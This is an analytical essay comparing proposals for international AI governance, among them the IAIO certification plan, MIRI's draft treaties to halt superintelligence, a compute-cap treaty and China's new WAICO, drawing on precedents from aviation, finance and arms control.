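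The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in November 2026 that Brussels was pursuing global AI rules through the UN, the G7 and the G20 because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders. Euratom's arrangement with the IAEA is one model for connecting a European regulator to a global agency. Under a 1973 agreement, Euratom inspects civilian nuclear plants in member states that have no nuclear weapons, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings with its own measurements. A global AI agency could check the AI Office's evaluations in a similar way, but the EU would first have to give the agency access to confidential information about the models.

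## A proposed organization that certifies countries' AI rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge how well each government regulates its own companies, whereas the EU regulates companies directly. The IAIO would set minimum standards and certify the countries that met them, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI with the rest. The paper's twelve authors worked at universities, research institutes and Microsoft.

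No government has created the IAIO. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the organization's structure within six months. Britain hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023, but the governments there signed a general declaration and did not begin negotiating an agency.

Researchers still discuss the idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a similar scheme in which only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues included the IAIO in their review of proposed agreements, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, cites it.

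### How certification would work

Trager and colleagues sketch a set of standards built on three licenses, which each country would issue under its own law:

- **Models.** A company would need a license for any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Before training, it would tell its regulator what data and hardware it planned to use, and it or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
- **Companies.** A company that trains models with large amounts of computation would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
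- **Data centers.** An operator with more than about 1,000 specialized chips would have to account for every chip it bought and refuse to serve unlicensed companies.

Under the proposal, regulators were expected to revise the FLOP threshold over time, but it was low even in 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Belfield's figure, twenty times the threshold.

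Before certifying a country, the IAIO would check that the country's laws met the standards and that its regulator could enforce them. Unlike the IAEA, the IAIO would not inspect companies unless their home country asked. A small country without its own experts could have the IAIO monitor its companies, but would still have to punish violations itself. Trager and colleagues leave inspection to national regulators partly because foreign inspectors who learned how a company trained its best model might pass the method to a rival.

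Certified countries would enforce the system through trade. They could ban imports of AI products from uncertified countries, and of other goods that contain or depend on such AI, and they could refuse to export chips to those countries. In the weaker version of the plan, each country decides whether to pass these bans, while in the stronger version a country must pass them to be certified. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, lists the import ban as one of the standards and the export ban as a possible addition.

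A country that punishes a violator with sanctions loses some trade, so each country often hopes that the others will do it. The stronger version of the IAIO would discourage this, because a country that kept trading with a violator would risk its own certificate.

Suppose country A is certified and country B is not. B's AI companies earn $10 billion a year, $4 billion of it from customers in A and other certified countries.

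1. B lets a company train a model with 10^25 FLOP without a license, and the IAIO refuses to certify B.
2. A bans the company's chatbot. It also bans cars from a third country if their software uses the company's model. Other certified countries do the same, and B's companies lose the $4 billion.
3. A refuses to sell B the 20,000 chips that B needs for a new data center.
4. B passes a licensing law and asks the IAIO to monitor its companies. The IAIO certifies B, and trade resumes.

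The ban on cars would be the hardest part to enforce, because a customs officer cannot see which AI model a carmaker used. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. Chips are a better target because, according to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

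### Who would run the IAIO

Trager and colleagues describe the trade rules in much more detail than the organization itself.

| Question | What they propose | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits and votes? | A board with members from frontier AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society | The number of seats, how to fill them and the voting rule |
| How are the chair and the executive head chosen? | The board could elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas | Both posts |
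| Whom do decisions bind, and who enforces them? | States apply the standards and the trade bans through their own laws | Any appeal for a state that loses its certificate |
| What does the UN see? | All UN members could contribute to the design of the system | Whether the IAIO would belong to the UN, report to it or admit its representative |

The IAIO could be a UN organization like ICAO, an independent nonprofit or a partnership between governments and private groups. The paper describes it as an independent nonprofit when listing the system's elements, but leaves the question open elsewhere. According to the paper, a private body would probably work faster, while an intergovernmental one would probably have more legitimacy. The paper's main example of a private body is ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet domain names. ICANN works well, though some states complain that they have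 too little influence over it.

Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They expect these seats to change hands as other states catch up. This may be optimistic, since the IAEA's reserved seats have been permanent in practice. Trager and colleagues also mention weighted votes and decisions by consensus as ways to give powerful states more influence. They accept that such rules are less fair, but think powerful states might otherwise refuse to join.

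### Civil aviation as a model

The proposed organization is modeled mainly on three existing ones: ICAO; the International Maritime Organization, which audits states' rules for shipping; and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering.

ICAO's assembly elects the 36 members of its council every three years. Under the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, the assembly must give adequate representation to three groups: the states of chief importance in air transport, the other states that contribute most to facilities such as air traffic control, and states that ensure every major region is represented. No state has a permanent seat, so even a major aviation power must campaign. Australia's Department of Infrastructure, in *Australia—Candidate for Part I—ICAO Council* (2025), asked other members to re-elect Australia to the first group.

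The Council elects its president for a renewable three-year term. The president does not vote and need not be one of the members' delegates. The Council appoints the secretary general.

ICAO's Council needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a safety standard, and a majority of all member states can still reject it. If they don't, a single state can still opt out by notifying ICAO. The IAIO would be stricter, because a state would need to comply fully with its standards to keep its certificate.

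ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes the results. It cannot ground an airline, but its members can. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks for itself whether countries meet ICAO standards, and can bar the airlines of those that fail from flying to the United States. China accepts foreign flight crew licenses only if the country that issued them meets ICAO's minimum standards. A country that wants access to the largest markets therefore has to take the standards seriously.

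An audit can also lead to outside help. After ICAO found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved the problem. The IAIO would offer similar help to countries that lack AI regulators.

Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Common standards surely helped, but so did better aircraft, engines and navigation, and the accident figures cannot show how much each contributed.

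### The ruling on flight MH17

ICAO's Council can also rule on disputes between states about the Chicago Convention. This judicial power is separate from the audits, and the Council had never used it to decide the substance of a case before 2025.

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia in March 2022, and the UN Security Council learned of it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands and Australia submit complaint against Russia* (2022). Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, the Malaysian news agency Bernama reported.

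On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had broken Article 3 bis of the convention, which forbids states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO announced the result that day, and the Council adopted its written reasons on 30 June. Russia could not vote because it had lost its Council seat in 2022, and the convention bars parties to a dispute from voting on it. Australia and the Netherlands also asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them under the Council's supervision.

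Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. According to AP (2025), it contested the ruling "on all grounds", including the Council's jurisdiction and findings of fact. Under Article 86 of the convention, the appeal suspends the ruling until the court decides. The court had heard appeals from the Council in 1972 and 2020, but *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021) explains that those cases concerned only preliminary objections. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the judges to re-examine the law and the facts this time. They can reverse the Council, and their decision will be final and binding.

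Russia's main legal argument is that Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in war, so the convention did not apply to the conflict in eastern Ukraine and the Council had no right to hear the case. Alternatively, Russia disputes the standard of proof and the evidence, according to the ASIL, an American society of international lawyers. The Council reasoned that wartime operations do not break Article 3 bis if they follow the laws of war, so the article still seems to cover unlawful attacks.

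In *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, Pezzano (2026) argues that a state should not benefit from the Article 89 exception in a war it started by aggression. He concedes that the argument is difficult to apply to eastern Ukraine in 2014, because Russia's legal status as the aggressor is less clear there than in its full-scale invasion of 2022.

The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Russia was still pursuing the appeal and hoped to expose bias among the investigators. More than twelve years after the attack, the case had no final ruling. Such a procedure would be far too slow to stop a dangerous AI project. ICAO's audits are a better model for the IAIO, because national regulators can act on them without waiting for a judgment.

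### How a Financial Action Task Force listing hurts a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) pressures countries but has no power to bind them. The G7 governments created it in 1989 without a treaty. It has about forty members, but it expects nearly every country to follow its 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing.

FATF assessors examine a country's laws and use eleven tests to judge whether they work. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to assess results in a similar way, so that a country could not earn a certificate with a good law that nobody enforced. If the FATF finds serious weaknesses, it may put the country on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. The worst cases go on its "black list".

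A listing does not order the country to do anything. Its effect comes from other governments and from banks:

1. The FATF publishes the country's name. For a country on the black list, it also asks governments to require extra checks on transactions and, in the most serious cases, to take stronger countermeasures.
2. Governments apply the lists through their own banking laws. The EU, for example, relies heavily on them when it decides which countries' transactions need extra checks.
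3. Foreign banks ask more questions about payments, charge more or close accounts. They may do this even for a country on the grey list, because a fine for handling dirty money could cost them more than they earn there.
4. Companies in the listed country pay more to borrow and trade, and they press their government to make the changes that the FATF wants.

According to the FATF's own figures, which Trager and colleagues cite, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. This is good evidence that the pressure changes laws, but weaker evidence that the laws reduce crime. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

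An AI agency would lack one of the FATF's advantages. Almost all large international payments pass through banks that already have to check their customers. AI services have no equivalent checkpoint, since a user can reach a foreign model over the internet or download a copy of it. Chip sellers and large data centers could do some of the checking that banks do, but this would cover only developers who need a lot of computing power.

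### Could a large AI power ignore exclusion?

The threat of exclusion is strongest against countries that depend on foreign markets. Country B lost $4 billion of its $10 billion in sales, or 40 percent. A large power whose AI companies earned $100 billion, only $10 billion of it in certified countries, would lose 10 percent. It might well accept that loss to avoid outside rules.

A large power could also hurt the countries that excluded it. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to give up many of the best AI models, and American suppliers could stop selling them chips. Even in 2022, American companies attracted about $47 billion in private AI investment, compared with $13 billion for Chinese companies and $4 billion for British ones, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce.

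According to the proposal, leading states have their own reasons to join. They want to sell AI around the world under one set of rules and to avoid accidents abroad, which could turn the public against their products too. They would also keep control over their own companies and could have more influence on the board. If a global agreement proves too difficult, a few aligned countries could start the IAIO and use access to their markets to attract others.

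These incentives might be enough if the United States were a founder, because few countries could do without both its market and its chips, but they would be much weaker if it stayed outside. Trager and colleagues admit that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation. They also warn that the stronger version of their plan could unravel if a few key markets left, since the remaining members would lose more trade by enforcing the bans and gain less by staying.

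### Would the trade bans break WTO rules?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate between one another's products, but the IAIO would require them to treat products differently depending on the country where companies trained the AI. Trager and colleagues answer that the rules allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. A separate exception covers essential security interests. WTO rules also encourage members to base technical requirements on international standards, and the IAIO's standards could qualify.

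Judges would probably apply a "necessity test" to a ban that relied on the first exception. They would weigh four things:

- how important the goal is
- how much the ban contributes to it
- how severely the ban restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

The paper expresses confidence about the first point, because AI could threaten many lives, and concludes that a well-designed ban would probably pass the whole test. The fourth point looks harder, because a careful company in an uncertified country could argue that certified countries should test its model rather than ban it for its government's failings. The best answer is that a test of the finished model might miss dangers that arose during training, or the theft of the model from a poorly protected data center.

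Invoking the security exception may not avoid this argument. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that it could review whether a state had met the exception's conditions. But the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block a final ruling by appealing. Retaliation by an excluded country may therefore be a bigger risk than a defeat at the WTO.

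### Military AI

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. A government could therefore meet every standard while its army trained a more dangerous model in secret. Trager and colleagues recognize this danger and expect competition between armed forces to be more severe than competition between companies.

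They still favor starting with civilian AI because private companies build most of the leading models, governments are already discussing rules for them, and arms control is usually slow and often fails. Civilian rules could also make military AI safer, because armed forces buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers. Regulators could test monitoring methods on companies, then adapt them for military projects.

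This is a reasonable order of work, but the boundary between civilian and military AI would be hard to enforce. A company might train a model for the public and then adapt it for an army, or a government might take over a civilian project when it became powerful enough. The IAIO would have trouble checking, because governments often keep their military rules secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defense and national security out of its survey because it found that many countries exempt them from their AI laws and regulate them through unpublished documents.

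## Two draft treaties for an authority to stop superintelligence

The certification plan would let countries keep building more powerful AI as long as they regulated it well, and it would exempt military projects. Two draft treaties from 2025 would stop the most powerful AI everywhere, including in militaries, and create an agency to catch violators. Both came from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

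Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) with present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) under a council of 15 states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) keeps most of that draft's rules but replaces its council with one that begins with only the United States and China.

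Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that even this would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary. They concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents the November draft as an example of what governments could sign.

### What both drafts would ban

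Both drafts sort AI projects by the computation used in training.

| Training computation | Book's draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The ISIA must hear of the run in advance and can refuse it; 30 days of silence count as approval, unless the ISIA asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
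| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, unless the council makes an exception | Illegal, unless the agency's staff make an exception and neither the United States nor China vetoes it |

People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025. Developers had already published the weights of many of these models, so no agency could take them back.

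The drafts would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the agency monitors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so small unregistered groups would pose little danger with current methods. A hidden data center with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

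A fixed limit would become weaker as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to build today would take 10^24 in two years. Both drafts therefore also restrict research. The book's draft restricts research on almost any improvement in how developers train frontier models, and it lets the ISIA track the whereabouts of researchers who used to work on such methods. The milder November draft restricts only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. It lets inspectors follow researchers' employment but does not mention their whereabouts.

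### Fifteen seats and no veto

Under Article III of the book's draft, every party has one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year and adopts the budget. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat on the Executive Council, and the Conference elects the other ten members by region for two-year terms. This copies the Security Council's membership but leaves out the veto, which Baruch had wanted to remove only for punishments.

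The council elects its own chair and vice chair, though the draft does not fix their terms. The council also appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once. A two-thirds vote can remove the director-general early, which would give the ISIA a dismissal rule that the chemical weapons agency lacked in 2002.

The quorum is two thirds of the council, or ten members. The number of votes needed to order a challenge inspection is less clear, because Article III requires only "a majority". That means 8 votes if it refers to all members, but as few as 6 if it refers to those present, since only ten need to attend. Article X supports the first reading, since it requires "a majority of the Executive Council". For changes to technical rules, the draft counts only members present and voting. If the same method applied to inspections, three members could order one against the votes of two,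 with five abstaining. A final treaty would have to settle this, since the losing side in a close vote could be a nuclear power.

Appointing a director-general requires a two-thirds vote of the council, which is 10 votes if all 15 members count. The five permanent members cannot block a candidate whom all 10 elected members support, but they can if one elected member abstains or is absent. The candidate would then have nine votes, which is too few even if the council counts only yes and no votes (nine of 14 is 64 percent). The same arithmetic applies to exceptions from the training limit.

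On questions that need a simple majority, the elected members could outvote all five permanent members. For example, they could order an inspection of a military laboratory in the United States.

### Two seats and two vetoes

The November draft has no plenary and no chair. Its Executive Council starts with the United States and China and may later add members. Every member has a veto. The council can invite other parties to join a debate, but they cannot vote. A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a director-general, does the work of a secretariat.

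| Decision | Book's draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Order a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both the United States and China |
| Appoint the director-general | Two thirds of the council | Both |
| Find a party in breach | Majority of the council | Both |
| Amend the treaty | Every party must accept; if the council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days | Both; other parties have no vote |
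| Pay the budget | All parties | Council members |

The text requires consensus and does not exclude the accused state, so a council member could stop an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, bars both the accuser and the accused from voting. If China suspected a secret data center in Nevada, the United States could refuse an inspection. China could still use satellites, spies and informers, and it would probably treat the refusal as evidence of guilt.

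A deadlock has the opposite effect at a site that a government has declared, so the vetoes restrict declared projects more than hidden ones. An American company training a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from a Chinese inspector at its data center, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's approval. If the two countries stopped cooperating, legal training above 10^22 FLOP would end in both.

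A simple fix would be to bar council members from voting on inspections of their own territory. With only two members, either could then inspect the other on demand, up to the limit of 20 inspections a year that both drafts set for each country.

### An emergency cut in the training limit

Both drafts let the director-general change a limit without waiting for governments if delay would be a security risk. For example, if researchers discovered a method that made training ten times more efficient, the director-general could lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP.

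| Time | Book's draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The new limit applies everywhere | The new limit applies everywhere, though either country can arguably veto it at once |
| Council's decision | Members seek consensus for 24 hours, then vote; a majority of those present and voting is enough | The United States and China must both approve |
| After 30 days without approval | The limit returns to 10^24 FLOP | The limit returns to 10^24 FLOP |

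In the ISIA's council, a vote of 6 to 5 with 4 abstentions would keep the lower limit, so six of the ten elected members could keep it even if all five permanent members opposed it. A tie would restore the old limit.

The November draft leaves unclear whether a veto can end an emergency change within its first 30 days. Under one clause, emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", but another gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that quick decisions must survive a veto, which suggests that Washington or Beijing could cancel an emergency change on its first day.

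After 30 days, either country could restore the higher limit by doing nothing. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, and it would provide that protection if a government wanted to raise the permanent limit. But the same rule makes a lower limit hard to keep, and the agreement would need lower limits if algorithms continued to improve.

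Neither text prevents a director-general from reissuing the same order on day 31. The council could respond by dismissing the director-general, which would take two thirds of the ISIA's council or, under the November draft, the agreement of both countries.

### Inspections and disputes

Under both drafts, a party that suspects another sends it a letter and informs the director-general and the council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the letter and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection.

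Once the council has approved an inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. During this time, inspectors or officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The deadline is much shorter than the 108 hours that a chemical inspection can take from the team's arrival in the country, and it should be short enough to stop anyone from driving away with thousands of chips. It might not stop them from sending a trained model out over the internet, because the drafts mention no control over the site's network.

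Both the accused state and the state that asked for the inspection must also approve the members of the inspection team. A government could delay the inspection by rejecting one inspector after another. The agency would keep lists of inspectors whom governments had approved in advance, but these would help only if they were long enough and governments could not withdraw names during a crisis.

Both drafts rely heavily on whistleblowers. Governments would have to protect people who report violations, offer them and their families asylum, and void secrecy contracts that forbid such reports. Scher and colleagues hope that some people in a secret project would fear superintelligence and report the project.

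If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, order a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Neither draft creates a court where a state or company could appeal.

### Protective actions

Article XII of each draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The party could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data center. It does not need the council's permission, and it can act against another party, a country that never joined or one that has left.

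The drafts set conditions:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The state must publish a statement that names its targets and says when it will stop.
- It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government.
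- It must stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target gives up its chips, or it decides for itself that the threat is over.

Other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalize a state that acted without good reason. But under the November draft, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

Article II widens this power by presuming that any unauthorized development above the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. If a company secretly used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to develop a translation model, other states would have grounds to act under Article XII. Bombing the company would hardly be proportionate, but the state that wanted to bomb it would be the first to judge whether it was.

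Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They prefer to state it because they think their agreement depends on deterrence, and a government is easier to deter if it knows exactly what will bring an attack. Stating the threat also lets them set limits on the use of force. Their precedents are Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. They say these precedents show that such measures are feasible, not that they will work. The 2025 strikes are a discouraging example because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since.

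The legal basis is weak. Both drafts rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run is not an armed attack, and experts disagree about how dangerous any particular run would be.

Governments could not easily fix this by writing a new right into a treaty. *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament* (Koplow, 2016) considers a treaty that would let a new body, in which no state had a veto, authorize force against states that kept nuclear weapons. It points out that Article 103 of the UN Charter puts the Charter above any other treaty. This objection applies more strongly to the MIRI drafts, because they would let a single state decide to attack. Parties could perhaps agree not to call a strike aggression, but their agreement would not bind a country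 that never joined.

The threat of force would also be least credible where it mattered most, between the United States and China. The United States might bomb a data center in a small country, but bombing one in China could start a nuclear war. Between them, the agreement would depend on each preferring a mutual halt to a race and being able to see that the other had halted.

### Countries that stay out or leave

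A country outside the agreement could not lawfully buy AI chips, or the machines to make them, from any party unless the agency made an exception. It would also need special permission to buy other advanced chips, including the processors in modern phones. Scher and colleagues expect access to chips to attract members. They would still let outsiders rent monitored chips in party countries over the internet, but suggest that parties could end this too if necessary.

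Taiwan is a special problem because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying an existing nuclear inspection arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could likewise declare itself bound by an AI agreement and open its factories to inspectors.

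A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking machines, or make them permanently unusable. It can still be subject to protective actions after it leaves.

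These terms respond to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built bombs. But a government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to surrender its chips first, and the clause gives nobody a new way to make it do so. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that their draft omits. Each side could install switches that permanently disable the other's data centers. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put their main data centers in third countries that would confiscate them if an owner left the agreement. These methods could work without an attack, but they would let a rival shut down a country's AI services during an unrelated dispute.

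### What the UN gets

Neither draft provides for regular reports to the UN or a UN representative on the council. The book's draft borrows more from the UN. Unlike the November draft, it reserves seats for the Security Council's permanent members and bases each party's financial contribution on the UN's own budget scale.

Both drafts list an appeal to the Security Council among the steps to take before a protective action, if there is time. The commentary on the book's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* says the ISIA's council may take its recommendations to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as the chemical weapons agency can. The notes to the November draft say much the same. The articles themselves do not require the council to do this, so the Security Council might learn of a violation only when a state asked it to act, or from the public statement that accompanied an attack.

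### Why start with only two countries?

Scher and colleagues designed their council around the United States and China, whose cooperation they consider indispensable. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They think the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join.

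They also argue that a small council could change the rules faster, which matters because AI methods change so quickly. They doubt that either government would trust an international agency to watch the other, so the technical body must pass everything it learns to both, and each government does its own verification with its own intelligence services. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against a common threat. On that view a two-member council is natural, since allies at war do not usually let neutral countries vote on strategy.

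Scher and colleagues write that their council imitates the "Board of Governors" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, presumably meaning the IAEA's. The comparison is strained because the IAEA's Board is much larger and none of its members has a veto.

The November draft would place heavy obligations on countries without a council seat. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors, but France would have no vote on the limit. The two council members could amend the agreement without French consent, and if France objected and left, it would have to give up its chips. The draft leaves room to negotiate more seats, and it anticipates that powerful countries will join only if the agreement serves their interests. France, Britain, India and Japan would probably insist on seats before joining. Each new seat would bring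 another veto, so a council of six would lose much of the speed that justified having two members.

The draft's inspection rules also favor powerful countries. Sensitive data centers, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, might admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automatic monitoring. The paper acknowledges that other countries might find this unfair. These data centers would also be an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

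The book's draft avoids most of these complaints, but it would require the United States and China to accept inspections ordered by a council in which they held two of its fifteen votes. That is conceivable, since both have agreed to chemical weapons inspections that they cannot veto. But both consider AI essential to their future power, and neither thought that about chemical weapons.

Under either council, an agency that tracks chips, reads training code and questions researchers could also help governments suppress their citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement carries this risk, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but for someone who doubts that, the agreement would immediately reduce freedom in return for a speculative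 benefit.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept everything at once, so they sketch a series of steps. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and share information about AI hardware. They would then make confidential yearly disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. Before agreeing to any ban, they would test ways to verify how chips are used. The early steps need no council and would show whether the two governments could verify anything together.

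### A computation limit first, an agency later

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), leaves most of the institutional questions for later. It proposed the same limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues credit the text to both Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, so it could start without the United States or China, though it would then achieve little.

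The compute-cap treaty requires its parties to negotiate "in good faith" to create an agency, but it sets up no council, voting rule or director-general. The future agency would enforce the treaty, adjust the limits and study how to control powerful AI. It could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Until the agency existed, the parties would review the limits at yearly meetings in Geneva and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Starting without an agency would make the treaty easier to sign but slow to respond to an emergency, since no official would have the power to impose a lower limit for 30 days while governments debated.

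Its ban covers possessing and using AI above the limit as well as developing it, while the MIRI drafts let people keep running old models. Read literally, the ban would have outlawed GPT-4, which millions of people were already using in 2023.

The compute-cap treaty gives the UN a larger role than either MIRI draft. Parties must report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, and the UN Secretary-General keeps the treaty's official records. A party that wants to leave must notify the Secretary-General, explain its reasons and wait six months. The treaty neither authorizes force nor requires a departing state to surrender its chips.

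### Safety institutes with the power to order a pause

Scholefield and colleagues end their 2025 review by proposing a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would not ban large models outright. It relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have such institutes or similar bodies, and five institutions in China share comparable work.

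1. The institutes choose a computation threshold and revise it as AI changes.
2. A developer that wants to exceed the threshold lets an institute or another public body test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors can check the company's security and management.
3. The developer has to convince the institutes that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If they decide that it does, governments must make the company pause.

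The institutes would judge the danger, but governments would enforce the pause. No institute could close a data center itself, and the proposal contains nothing like protective actions. The main difference from the MIRI drafts is that a company could build a model of any size if the model passed the tests. Scholefield and colleagues admit that testers do not yet know how to make tests reliable and comprehensive. A dangerous model could therefore pass, which is the main argument for a fixed limit. The main objection to such a limit is that it would also stop large models that are safe.

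The proposal does not explain how the institutes would reach a joint decision. Security rules may prevent an institute from examining foreign models closely, so the American institute would probably test American models and the others would have to accept its results. If the British institute thought an American model too dangerous and the American one disagreed, the treaty would need a rule to settle the dispute. Letting any institute order a pause would give each country a veto over its rivals' companies. Requiring the home country's agreement would let a government protect its own companies, as the November draft lets the United States and China block inspections of themselves.

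## The World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Its main purpose is to spread AI, whereas the draft treaties against superintelligence, which no government has adopted, aim to restrain it.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at an AI conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Its charter was still secret. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, the emphasis had moved from rules to practical help. President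 Xi Jinping presented the organization in a speech as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, the first 29 signatories were China, twelve other Asian states, ten African states, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37, and by 9 November China's foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members. Neither the United States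 nor any EU country was among the 37.

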